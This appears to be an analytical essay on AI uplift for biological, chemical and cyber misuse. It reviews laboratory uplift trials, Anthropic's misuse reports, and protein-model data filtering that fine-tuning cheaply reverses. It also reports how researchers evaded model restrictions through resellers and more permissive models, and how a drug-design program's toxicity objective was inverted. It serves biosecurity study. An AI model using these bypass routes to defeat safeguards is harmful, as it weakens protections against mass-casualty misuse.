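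The cult's organisation may explain its failures as much as its lack of skill does. GSN describes a chief biologist who had specialised in the wrong branch of biology, and leaders who exaggerated their progress to please the cult's head. Even lax police pursuit made the group shelve its programmes several times. Aum is the best evidence on what a well-funded private group could do in the 1990s, but it is only one group and had several problems at once, so nobody can tell which mattered most.

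### Three physicists and a library

The most famous evidence on the other side comes from Livermore's own Nth Country Experiment, which began in 1964 and was named after the worry that an unknown number of further countries would get the bomb. As the National Security Archive (2025) recounts from declassified documents, two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, set out to design a credible nuclear weapon from unclassified sources. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The laboratory expected the work to take one year, but it took about three, part-time, and ended with a detailed design.

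The supervisors communicated with the physicists only in writing, because a look of surprise might give something away. This was a sensible precaution, since an expert's reaction to a proposal can convey just one bit of information and still answer a yes-or-no question that would otherwise take months of work.

The experiment shows that capable people could reach a plausible paper design without secret documents or help from weapons designers. The participants may still have relied on tacit knowledge from their years of training in physics. James Frank, the Livermore weapons designer who edited the report, placed all three in the top quarter of American physics PhDs and doubted that just any three physicists could have succeeded. They also knew from the start that a bomb was possible, unlike the scientists at Los Alamos.

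Whether the design would have worked is less clear. Nobody built it, and the organisers had excluded engineering and fabrication from the start. Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, found that Livermore's calculations disagreed with some of the physicists' predictions, and that reviewers thought the physicists were too confident about the expected yield. Government censors have blacked out most of the rest. Decades later, Dobson remembered Frank telling them that the explosion would have been "on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima". Wellerstein suspects the yield would have been a few kilotons at most, and considers the experiment poor evidence that nuclear weapons are easy to design.

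Documents that the National Security Archive published in 2025 offer slight support for the opposite view. In them, Frank tells official audiences that the experiment was a success, though he may have meant only that the physicists had finished a credible design. He did not think that designs contain all the knowledge. He rejected the old belief that the secret of the bomb would fit on "a few pieces of paper", and said most technical people would expect understanding to be much harder to transfer.

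### Weeks or years?

Jia and colleagues, who draw on about sixty years of combined laboratory experience, object to treating tacit knowledge as a single barrier. They say the term now covers everything from using a pipette to judgement that takes a career to develop. They estimate how long each kind of laboratory skill takes to learn.

| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
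| Carrying out a written procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to other equipment or conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

Many people learn the easier skills. Jia and colleagues cite 131,500 biology degrees awarded in the United States in 2022, and 7,500 students, some still at school, who enter an international bioengineering competition each year. These figures are weaker evidence that someone working alone and in secret could learn the same skills, because most of those students had teachers, equipped laboratories and classmates to ask. The times in the table are estimates by experienced scientists rather than trial results.

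Ben Ouagrham-Gormley makes the opposite complaint, that analysts define tacit knowledge too narrowly. She argues that they treat it as a set of tips that better tools could put into words, and leave out unconscious habits, the shared knowledge of teams and the organisation of the work. In her view, no individual can hold all of it. In covert programmes, the secrecy that protects the work also stops members from learning from one another.

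Jia and colleagues accept that expert judgement is a real barrier for novices, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley accepts that scientists can put some tacit knowledge into words. They disagree mainly about which skills a person would need to cause a dangerous outcome. Jia and colleagues believe that the simplest forms of misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so years of expert judgement may be irrelevant. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley has in mind a finished weapon, which takes several stages of work, each needing different expertise.

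Much of the historical record concerns the second kind of goal. The Soviet and American militaries wanted large numbers of dependable weapons, and MacKenzie notes that every well-documented nuclear programme after 1945 seems to have treated its first bomb as a step towards a better arsenal. The record therefore can't show how much skill a less ambitious project would need. Aum is the closest thing to a test, and its failure in biology counts somewhat against SecureBio's view, but it happened long before today's equipment existed or anyone could ask a chatbot for help.

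### Can a patient adviser put it into words?

Weak tacit knowledge often stays unwritten because writing everything down would be endless, and an author can't guess which detail a reader will need. An adviser has an easier task, because the learner's question shows which detail is missing. The designer who gave up on his textbook could presumably still answer a trainee's question about a particular problem. A language model can do this at any hour, as often as the learner likes, using what thousands of people have written about their own mistakes. Revill and Jefferson, in a paper on bioterrorism, argue that earlier information and communications technology had already helped to partly erode tacit knowledge in the field.

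Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that an AI model's instructions are still explicit knowledge. She argues that a beginner can't tell good advice from bad, and cites experiments in which AI-generated laboratory instructions contained critical errors. Even correct advice has to suit the local water, equipment and materials. An expert could judge the advice better but would still need to test it in the laboratory. The objection about errors will weaken as models improve, but the one about local conditions should last longer, because a model can't account for a kiln that runs hot at the back unless the potter notices something odd and describes it well.

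An adviser can suggest what to practise and how to correct a fault, but someone learning a physical skill still has to practise it. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge*, an essay on AI and biological risk, likens biology to plumbing and surgery, which people learn by failing repeatedly under a mentor. But if SecureBio's estimates are right, the purely manual part takes only weeks to learn, and the mentor's main contribution is explaining the failures. An AI model might be able to do some of that explaining, and researchers have begun to test this with novices in real laboratories.

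Communal knowledge is the hardest of the three to replace. A model is trained on text from more disciplines than any one scientist has studied, so it may supply some of what a team's specialists would otherwise tell one another. But it can't supply what a team learns about its own site and people, because that knowledge doesn't exist until the team has done the work.

### The bits that practice supplies

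An adviser could matter even when the instructions are short, because learning by trial and error can be slow. Suppose a beginner is learning to fire celadon and can see only whether the pots from each firing came out well or badly. If both results are equally likely, each firing provides one bit of information. If nine firings in ten fail, the average falls to about 0.47 bits, because the beginner already expects most of the failures. A beginner who needs 100 bits of know-how about the kiln would then need more than 200 firings.

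An experienced potter learns far more from a ruined pot than a novice does. A grey patch, a crack and a blister each point to a different fault. With an adviser who can interpret these signs, a potter might get five or ten bits of information from each firing instead of half a bit, to use invented numbers. In general, practice provides information that isn't counted in the length of the written instructions. Good advice increases how much someone learns from each attempt, so they need fewer attempts, and it adds little to the recipe.

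For laboratory work, a low conditional task complexity, measured in bits, would show only that the written part of the capability is compact. The capability could still require months of practice or a team that took years to form. At Stepnogorsk, production took five years even though the whole written part arrived at once.

Keeping a short passage out of a model may hold back someone who already has the skills, if the passage isn't easy to find elsewhere. A beginner may gain more from patient help with failed attempts. That help relies on broad scientific competence, which is much harder to remove from a model than a few pages of text.

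## Do language models give people dangerous skills they lacked?

Researchers measure uplift by giving a language model to some people and not to others, then comparing how well they do. Suppose a pottery school wants to know whether a chatbot helps beginners fire celadon. It recruits a couple of hundred beginners and randomly gives half of them the chatbot. If the beginners chose for themselves, the keenest might all pick the chatbot, and the school couldn't tell whether the chatbot or their keenness had helped them. Both groups can use the internet, because uplift is usually measured against what people can do with internet access alone.

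Before the trial starts, the school chooses an *endpoint*, the result that will count as success, such as three sound green pots within eight weeks. A judge who doesn't know which beginners had the chatbot then marks the pots. A strict endpoint is closer to what the school cares about, but few beginners will reach it, and a trial with few successes can easily miss a real effect.

The chance that a trial detects an effect of a given size is its *statistical power*. If the school expects success rates of p₁ and p₂ in the two groups, a 90% chance of detecting the difference requires roughly this many people in each:

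n = 8.57 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The factor 8.57 comes from the 90% target and a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the chatbot doubles the success rate from 20% to 40%, n is about 86, but it rises to about 470 if the doubling is from 5% to 10%.

Researchers can't have participants build a real weapon, so they test a safer proxy. Some mark written plans or exam answers, and others set laboratory tasks with harmless organisms. Success on a proxy may overstate the danger, because participants don't have to buy equipment, hide what they are doing or join the steps into one project. Failure may understate it, because a determined person could spend years on the work and get better at using the model.

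### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The best-known early studies graded written work. In January 2024, Mouton, Lucas and Guest of RAND, an American research institute, reported on teams that planned hypothetical biological attacks. Teams with a language model did not produce significantly better plans than teams with only the internet. The same month, OpenAI published a study of GPT-4 with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. On a ten-point scale, the model raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25, and neither gain was statistically significant.

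Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial in a real laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Earlier hands-on studies were short or had no more than ten participants. Active Site, the non-profit behind the trial, recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and about half had a background in biological subjects.

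The participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The study randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers off, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Everyone worked alone on five tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The materials were harmless, and the team kept the tasks separate so they didn't add up to a working project. Staff stated the goal of each task but gave no instructions, and the people scoring the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

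The preregistered main endpoint was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with models completed all three, compared with five without.

| Task | Internet only (76 people) | With models (77 people) | Ratio of success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate pipetting | 59 (77.6%) | 63 (81.8%) | 1.05 |
| Growing cells | 42 (55.3%) | 53 (68.8%) | 1.25 |
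| Assembling DNA | 14 (18.4%) | 12 (15.6%) | 0.85 |
| Producing a harmless virus | 9 (11.8%) | 14 (18.2%) | 1.54 |
| Measuring RNA | 5 (6.6%) | 8 (10.4%) | 1.58 |
| All three core tasks | 5 (6.6%) | 4 (5.2%) | 0.79 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The difference in growing cells came closest, and people with models also finished that task about six days sooner. Among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with models grew cells successfully, compared with 62.5% of the others, a significant difference. But the team tested several outcomes without correcting for the number of tests, so one significant result is only modest evidence.

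People with models did get further before they failed. Hong and colleagues divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, and the completion rate was higher in the model group for every step except the last step of assembling DNA.

More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher. Hong and colleagues had expected far fewer to succeed, because this work depends on clean technique and judging cells by eye, which people traditionally learn from a mentor. The result supports SecureBio's view that beginners can learn some laboratory skills in weeks, at least when someone else has equipped the laboratory.

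Participants sent the models an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% never uploaded a photograph, even though one might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Manual technique may be easier to learn by watching someone than by reading advice, or the participants may not have been using the models well. Participants who used the models more were not significantly more successful at growing cells.

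### How large an effect could the trial have missed?

Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. The formula above gives about 72 people per group for those rates, and they aimed for 75. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (nine or ten successes in the model group) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

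The lack of a statistically significant difference is therefore weak evidence that the models had no effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with the models cutting the completion rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by about 2.6. In percentage points, the interval runs from a drop of 9.9 to a rise of 6.9, which excludes the rise of more than 20 points that the team had planned for.

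Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks to get a more precise estimate. Participants using the models succeeded about 1.4 times as often on a typical task, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this method after seeing how few people had finished, so the estimate deserves less weight than the registered endpoint. Still, it makes a large benefit from mid-2025 models unlikely for people like these participants.

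Those models are well out of date. One of the trial's researchers writes in a post for METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, that four new leading models appeared while the trial was running. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. The post proposes running such trials about every six months and using quicker written tests in between. This would work for closed models, because their developers can strengthen the safeguards after a worrying result, but not for open-weight models.

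### When the advice was wrong

Some commentators took the Active Site result as proof that text can't replace laboratory experience. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, tested that explanation by reviewing the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. The reanalysis, a joint project of SecureBio and RAND, focused on DNA assembly. That task starts with choosing components and a method, which participants can do entirely at a computer.

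Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested materials. Rodriguez and colleagues checked what each person had used in their final attempt and found that only 33 had used the right components, 29 of whom had also used a suitable method. The original analysis had counted 56 people as having requested the right materials. Since only 12 of them succeeded, most of the failures appeared to happen during the lab work, but many of the 56 had also requested wrong components.

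Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 ended with a plan that could not have worked however good their technique was. The models had often given them wrong advice. These 31 people lacked a small amount of explicit knowledge, since a correct plan would fit in a few lines. Hong and colleagues had also noticed that the models gave wrong answers on this task, but their count did not show how often those answers led to mistakes in the lab.

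Of the 29 people with a workable plan, 12 succeeded. That is 41%, about twice the 21% implied by the original count of 56. Rodriguez and colleagues say only that the success rate for the hands-on part could be "as high as 41%". People who found a workable plan may also have been more careful or more able at the bench, so the others might have done worse even with the same plan. Because the count uses each person's final attempt, someone who started with a good plan, failed at the bench and switched to a bad one counts as a planning failure. This also makes the hands-on step look easier than it was. On the other hand, some of the 17 who failed with a workable plan may have run out of time.

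If all 60 had had a workable plan and succeeded at the 41% rate, about 25 people would have assembled the DNA instead of 12. That estimate is optimistic for the reasons above, but it shows how many more people better advice might have helped. In the internet group, 14 people assembled the DNA without a model. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and give better answers to poorly written questions. They expect future trials to find more uplift, but nobody has yet published a repeat of the full trial with those models.

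### Tests on a computer

Uplift was much larger when people could do the whole task on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested novices on eight sets of biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. SecureBio collaborated on the study with Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers. Ten people without scientific backgrounds answered written questions, alternating between using models and using only the internet. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, mostly did one long computing task each, either with models or without.

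After statistical adjustment, novices with models were accurate just over 17% of the time, compared with about 5% without them, or roughly 3.4 times as often. The headline figure of "4.16 times more accurate" is an odds ratio, which compares successes per failure, so it exaggerates the change in accuracy when read as a simple multiple. The improvement is large, but novices with models still got about five answers in six wrong, and at that rate a project that needs many correct decisions in a row would remain difficult.

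On a test of practical virology, novices using language models scored 27.7%, novices without them scored 5.1%, and experts with only the internet scored 22.2%. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison. The comparison may favor the novices, because they had ample time while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models often scored higher alone than novices did using them, as on a molecular biology test where the models scored 49.2% and the novices 25.3%.

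Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of the participants who had access to models gave no sign of difficulty in overcoming the models' safeguards. This figure comes from participants' written comments, so it is weaker evidence than a direct test of the safeguards. The models were from 2025, and developers have strengthened their safeguards since.

These results are compatible with Active Site's. On a written test, the novice only has to submit an answer, which the model may have supplied in full. In the laboratory, the novice still has to carry out the physical work. The Active Site novices also had to plan an entire task themselves, whereas the decision that matters is already identified in a test question.

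The models made no significant difference on one set of problems, a long virology task. People with them scored 53.4%, and people without them scored 58.2%. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because they gave both groups the key scientific paper. If so, much of the models' help on other problems may have come from finding and explaining published material, which would add little for someone who already had the right document. But the result isn't conclusive, because the team accidentally left out part of the task's instructions and some models refused to help.

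### Developers' trials and real cyberattacks

Developers run smaller trials before releasing their models, usually judging participants by the plans they write. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic found notable uplift in its 2025 trials on planning how to acquire a bioweapon, which contributed to its decision to put stricter protections on Claude Opus 4. They also note that earlier uplift studies had as few as eight to ten participants. In groups that small, one unusually able person can change the average.

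The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial by the AI company Reflection in which novices used either its Beam model or the open-weight Kimi K3 to write a plan for reconstructing a virus. Markers checked the plans against 14 criteria. Reflection wanted to know whether releasing Beam would add to the danger from Kimi K3, which was already available. This comparison is reasonable for one release, but it makes each new model look safer as existing models improve. The trial included no laboratory work, and Reflection treats it as only one piece of evidence about biological risk.

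Public evidence on chemistry is thinner. No public randomised trial of whether models help people with hands-on chemical work appears to exist.

In computer security, some of the evidence comes from real crimes. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes misuse of Claude that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The attackers included a political activist, several separate criminals and a state espionage group. Each attacked many victims, in campaigns that Anthropic judges would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. One attacker went from first access to bulk data theft in hours.

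These cases have no comparison group, so Anthropic had to estimate what the attackers could have done without AI. It also chose the most notable cases, which can't show how much a typical criminal gains. But the cases show actual harm, which a trial with a proxy can't. Cyberattacks also take place on computers, so a model can do much of the work itself instead of relying on a beginner to do it by hand.

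### From skill to risk

So far, researchers can only use expert judgement to estimate how much more dangerous the world would be if novices became better at laboratory work. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate predictions. Before they saw the Active Site results, their median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group would finish. Virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, at 30% and 40%, and superforecasters' were the most accurate, at 8% and 16%.

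The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. After 65 of them learned the trial's results, their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters disagreed widely, with the middle half of the estimates in the first survey running from 0.005% to 1%.

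Parry and colleagues then asked what that risk would be if a repeat of the trial found more uplift. The median estimate was 0.7% if 25% of people with models finished, against 5% of those without, and 1.3% if half of the participants succeeded. So a fivefold increase in novices' success corresponded to roughly a doubling of the risk. That makes sense if skill is only one of several obstacles, and if accidents and trained people account for much of the existing risk.

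Even the smaller increase, from 0.3% to 0.7%, would mean an average of 400 extra deaths a year if each such outbreak killed 100,000 people, and a severe pandemic could kill many times more. But these percentages are opinions about an event that forecasters can't practise predicting, and they don't measure the effect of a model. The same forecasters expected only 7% of the model group to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. They made those forecasts before Rodriguez and colleagues showed how much of the failure came from errors that newer models avoid.

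### Beginners or experts?

Many critics think novice trials study the wrong people. Someone with training can ask precise questions and recognise a bad answer, so a new model may become useful to experts well before it can guide a beginner. If so, waiting for novices to succeed would mean noticing the danger late. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, suggests that people with even basic university training in biology may gain more from models than novices do.

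Some written trials support this view. In OpenAI's 2024 study, experts gained more than students, though neither group's gain was statistically significant. Anthropic later reported that biologists with doctorates did 1.97 times as well on a virus-reconstruction exercise with Claude Opus 4.5 as with the internet alone. In a trial of 33 such biologists that Anthropic reported in 2026, the average score was 0.64 out of 1 with a model and 0.37 without, but even the best plans were not fully workable.

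The evidence is weaker for laboratory work. Hall's Scientific American article, *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory. There appears to be no public randomised trial of experts doing hands-on dual-use work. According to the METR post, such a trial would be harder to run because experts are difficult to recruit, success in new research is hard to define, and the work would need closer oversight.

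The main reason to study novices is that they far outnumber experts. Suppose there are a thousand novices for every trained biologist, and both groups are equally likely to want to cause harm. Experts then pose the larger danger only if they are more than a thousand times as likely to succeed, which could be true for work that novices almost never complete. A model that raised novices' chances from nearly nothing to a few per cent would make them the larger danger, even if it helped each expert more.

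Anthropic's September 2026 report gives a rare view of what trained people actually ask for. It describes five biology cases, all involving working scientists who reached Claude from regions where Anthropic doesn't offer it:

- A platform served dozens of life-science researchers, some with military links. Anthropic's classifiers blocked a grant application for work on making a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible, and the platform later sent such requests to more permissive models.
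- A researcher spent weeks planning work on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The classifiers restricted this person to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged that the help was mostly clerical and the uplift limited.
- A customer of an access reseller used Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application on poxviruses and the immune system in about an hour. The proposal focused on weakening the virus, so the classifiers allowed it.
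- Two researchers used Claude in separate projects to study or redesign toxins, largely for stated medical purposes. The classifiers mostly let this work through, because Anthropic had designed them to keep known weapons from novices.

Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists meant harm, and says the cases are not evidence of an imminent biological threat from people using Claude. The New York Times gave its article a more alarming headline, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, and quoted Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before publication and called its findings "chilling examples". Outsiders can't check the details because Anthropic withheld the names of the people, institutions and countries. The company also has a commercial interest in the subject, since it recommends that developers offer advanced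 biology only to users they have vetted.

The cases support the critics on one point, that capable scientists want these models enough to evade restrictions and that safeguards meant for beginners don't cover much of what these scientists do. But the cases are poor evidence of the size of the uplift. Anthropic estimated it in only one of the five, where it was small and the models were old. Saving an expert an hour on a grant application may speed up dangerous research, but it doesn't give anyone a skill they lacked.

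### The comparison nobody has made

None of these trials shows how much danger a developer would prevent by withholding hazardous knowledge, because none compares a model with the same model without that knowledge. The Active Site and Zhang trials compared people who had a model with people who didn't. Any uplift they found could have come from specialised facts, general scientific competence, or the model's ability to search, explain and answer follow-up questions. Removing the specialised facts would leave most of that competence and ability in place.

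The results are mixed. Rodriguez and colleagues found that wrong advice on one short step ruined many attempts, so a model that lacks the knowledge for such a step may leave a novice stuck. But people in the internet group completed the same step without a model, so withholding that knowledge from a model would only delay someone who kept searching. In the long virology task, the models gave no measurable benefit once everyone had the key paper. If that result holds up, a document someone already has can replace some of the knowledge a model would provide.

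Zhang and colleagues also observed that refusals often hindered novices less than plausible wrong answers did, because a person who gets a refusal knows to look elsewhere. A gap in a model's knowledge might affect uplift quite differently depending on whether the model responds with "I don't know" or a confident fabrication.

A direct test would need three groups: one with the internet, one with the internet and an ordinary model, and one with the internet and a version of that model without the hazardous knowledge. The difference between the last two would be the benefit of withholding that knowledge. The design is feasible, since researchers already assign people to different models. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a model-training program run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed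 about 4.4 hours to match what the others did in eight.

For laboratory work, such a trial would have to be large. Suppose 15% of novices succeeded with the ordinary model and 10% with the filtered one. By the formula for statistical power, detecting that difference would take about 745 people in each group, roughly ten times as many as Active Site had. Researchers could use fewer people if they measured time or intermediate steps, as METR did, or tested only the steps that depend on the missing knowledge. So far, experiments on withholding measure what a model can still answer, and nobody knows how closely that matches what a person could do with its help.

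## What separates harmful from harmless capability in biology, chemistry and cyber?

A trial that gives people a whole model can't show which part of the model's ability is dangerous. To withhold only that part, a developer has to know how it differs from the harmless parts. A harmful task may need a few specific facts that harmless tasks don't, use the same knowledge for a different goal, or need a higher level of a skill that harmless tasks also use.

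Pottery has examples of all three. A competent potter who has never heard the celadon rule lacks only one fact needed to make a green glaze. Someone who makes honest copies of old bowls may know exactly what a forger knows and differ only in their goals. Copper-red glazes and celadon both need a kiln that is short of oxygen, but copper red leaves much less room for error, so a potter who can fire celadon needs more of the same control to fire copper red.

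### What a developer can cut away

Specific facts are the easiest to remove. A model that had never seen the celadon rule could still answer questions about throwing bowls or building kilns. But when a fact is short, putting it back takes only the few bits needed to state it.

When a harmful task and a harmless one differ only in their goal, they need the same knowledge, so deleting that knowledge would disable both. For example, a route planner that keeps cyclists off steep hills needs the gradient of every road, and the same data would let it find the steepest route. Given the planner, switching from avoiding hills to seeking them takes one bit, so the conditional task complexity of the reversed task is close to zero. Deleting the gradients would prevent the reversal, but the planner could no longer find flat routes. The developer can only restrict who may change the setting or, with a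 language model, train the model to refuse. Neither control lasts long once the weights are public.

A developer can hold back general skill only by building a weaker model or delaying its release, and both leave every user worse off in some way. Removing particular documents doesn't work, because general skill is learned a little at a time from almost all of the training data. Potters learn the extra control needed for copper red glazes in the same way, from every firing, and image models learn to detect edges from images of all kinds. The level of skill that is dangerous also depends on the target, since coding ability that can't break into a well-maintained computer system may be enough to break into a neglected one.

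Most real tasks involve more than one of these differences. The novices in the Active Site trial needed specific facts, since wrong advice on one short step ruined many attempts. But many who had a workable plan probably still lacked the bench skills that any biology student needs.

### Models trained on DNA and proteins

The removal of specific knowledge is easiest to study in models that learn from biological sequences instead of text. A *genomic language model* learns from DNA, and a *protein language model* from proteins, which are chains of 20 kinds of amino acid. *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet* explains that pretraining usually consists of filling in missing parts of a sequence. Evo 2, a genomic model, predicts the next letter of DNA much as a chatbot predicts the next word. Researchers can then fine-tune such a model, for example to find the stretches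 of DNA that control when genes are active.

*The time window before biological AI spreads*, an article on how to govern biological AI models, reports that one of them, Evo 2, was trained on about 9 trillion DNA letters from all domains of life. Natural selection has shaped those sequences, so a model that learns their patterns can estimate what a mutation will do. These models are specialist tools that don't hold conversations or explain procedures. They are usually much smaller than the models behind leading chatbots, and their developers typically publish the weights.

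Sequence data are easier to filter than text for a language model, because public databases record which organism each sequence came from. A developer can use that label to exclude sequences from all viruses, or only from those that infect animals. With text, a person or a program has to judge what each page is about.

The label records only the organism, though, so it cleanly separates viruses from everything else but doesn't separate safe work from dangerous work. Vaccine researchers study the same viral proteins as would-be attackers, so excluding those proteins by group removes harmless uses along with harmful ones.

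Two well-known developers have made such cuts. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, report that Evo 2's training data leave out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. *The time window before biological AI spreads* describes the exclusion more narrowly, as viruses that can infect human cells, and says that it weakened the model's predictions about human viruses. The developers of ESM3-open, the public version of a protein model, left out a large set of viral proteins. This made the model's predictions about mutations in viral proteins substantially worse but hardly affected those for other proteins.

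Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) then fine-tuned Evo 2 on viral genomes that its developers had excluded from its training data. According to Maiwald and colleagues, this improved some of the model's dual-use abilities. Nobody knows how much of the lost ability it restored, because nobody has a version of Evo 2 originally trained with those genomes included to compare it with.

### Filtered models and their unfiltered twins

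Maiwald and colleagues, a group that includes staff of AISI and SecureBio, made that comparison for protein models. They trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, using the design of ESM-2, a popular protein model. At each size, they trained one model on a whole public database of proteins and others on copies with different groups of viral proteins removed. The removed groups ranged from only the proteins of viruses that infect people to all viral proteins and their close relatives in other organisms.

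The simplest test hides an amino acid and records the probability that the model gives to the right one. A blind guess among 20 amino acids has a loss of 4.3 bits. In the 650-million-parameter model, the widest exclusion increased the loss by about 0.23 bits per amino acid in viral proteins. For other proteins, the change was no more than about 0.01 bits at any model size.

In a more practical test, models rank mutations by how much they affect a protein, and researchers compare the ranking with laboratory measurements. A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. Filtering lowered the average score on viral proteins by 0.124 in the model with 3 billion parameters and by 0.068 in the one with 650 million, with no significant drop in smaller models. The models also predicted which parts of a folded protein touch one another. In the largest model, filtering lowered accuracy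 by 2.8 percentage points on viral proteins and raised it by 0.6 points on other proteins.

Filtering reduced larger models' ability to rank viral mutations more because they would otherwise have been better at it. From the smallest model size to the largest, the score on this task rose by 0.196 without filtering and by only 0.071 with it. On non-viral proteins, the filtered and unfiltered models improved equally.

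The effect of filtering varied between virus families. Among families with enough test sequences, one accounted for about 78% of the largest model's drop in performance at predicting hidden amino acids. The unfiltered models also predicted that family best. For two other families, filtering made almost no difference to the ranking of mutations. Filtering can only remove abilities that a model would otherwise have learned, so these results are weak evidence of what it would do for families that ESM-2 models handle badly with or without the data. Maiwald and colleagues note that other protein models do better on viruses.

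The knowledge was also quite specific to each group of viruses. When the researchers excluded only some viral families, the 650-million-parameter model got worse on those families and stayed about as good on the rest. A narrow exclusion had much of the effect of a wide one. Removing 4.8% of the database did only 1.6 times as much damage as removing 0.11%, even though it took out about 42 times as many entries. Viral proteins are in this way more like the celadon rule than like edge detection.

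### What fine-tuning restored

Filtering removed the capability cleanly, but the effect didn't last. When Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins excluded from the original training, the models caught up with their unfiltered counterparts, both at predicting hidden amino acids and, on average, at ranking mutations. Converted to chip rental prices, this recovery cost $47 to $79 at 3 billion parameters, about $15 at 650 million and little more than a dollar at 150 million. No model needed more than 1.4 billion tokens, less than half a per cent of the 315 billion it had originally trained on.

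This looks more like teaching than elicitation. The models relied on data from a viral family to predict it well and did not readily generalize from other families. The teaching still took few resources, because the models were small, the data were public and the models already had general skill with proteins.

Some of the lost ability to judge viral mutations was general skill that a model can learn from harmless proteins. When the researchers fine-tuned the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements from non-viral proteins alone, its average score for ranking viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214. The same fine-tuning also improved the unfiltered model, which stayed 0.091 ahead, so part of the ability comes only from viral data.

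The dollar figures cover computing but not the work of finding and preparing the sequences. Maiwald and colleagues consider this exclusion reasonable for proteins because most of the relevant data are public. They also trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so small differences between sizes could be due to chance. A larger limitation is that the tests measure how well a model predicts hidden amino acids, not how much harm it could cause, and no benchmark converts a drop in these scores into a reduction in risk.

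Recovering the filtered capability took more resources in larger models, and this might become an obstacle to recovery in much larger ones. For current models, filtering by organism works as long as the missing data are hard to get. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may also need to control access to the models, or to the data that would undo the filter. They recognised that their central finding could be an information hazard and did not release the models, the withheld data or the fine-tuning code.

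### A drug-design program with its goal reversed

In the best-known case in chemistry, researchers changed the goal of drug-discovery software. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes the exercise, which took place at a small American drug company. The company's software proposed new molecules and scored them on their predicted effects. Normally, predicted toxicity lowered a molecule's score. A Swiss government laboratory had invited the company to speak at a conference on how new technology might affect chemical and biological weapons, and the researchers prepared by making predicted toxicity raise the score instead.

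In less than six hours, the program proposed about 40,000 molecules that met the new target. Some were existing chemical weapons, and others appeared to be new. The researchers did not make any of them.

The program could already predict toxicity, because drug designers need to know what is poisonous to avoid it. A developer who removed that knowledge would also remove the feature that protects patients. The tool would then be less useful to honest chemists and might be more likely to propose something harmful by accident.

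The exercise shows less about the danger of someone making a weapon. A high score was a prediction that could have been wrong. Even if it was right, somebody would still have to work out how to make the molecule, obtain the ingredients, do the chemistry without being hurt and test the result. Aum Shinrikyo killed people with sarin, a chemical that was already known, and was limited by what it could do with sarin rather than by the lack of a new molecule. A list of new poisons might matter more to a state that wants to evade controls on known chemicals than to a small group.

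There is otherwise little public evidence on chemistry. The Urbina exercise was a single demonstration with software that predates today's chatbots, and it had no comparison group. No published study appears to have done for chemistry what Maiwald and colleagues did for proteins, which was to train matched models with and without a hazardous part of the data and measure how hard it was to restore what was missing. One reason is a lack of interest. Another is that chemical data have no label as convenient as "virus", because toxicity is a matter of degree and dose, and many medicines and pesticides are poisonous in the wrong amount.

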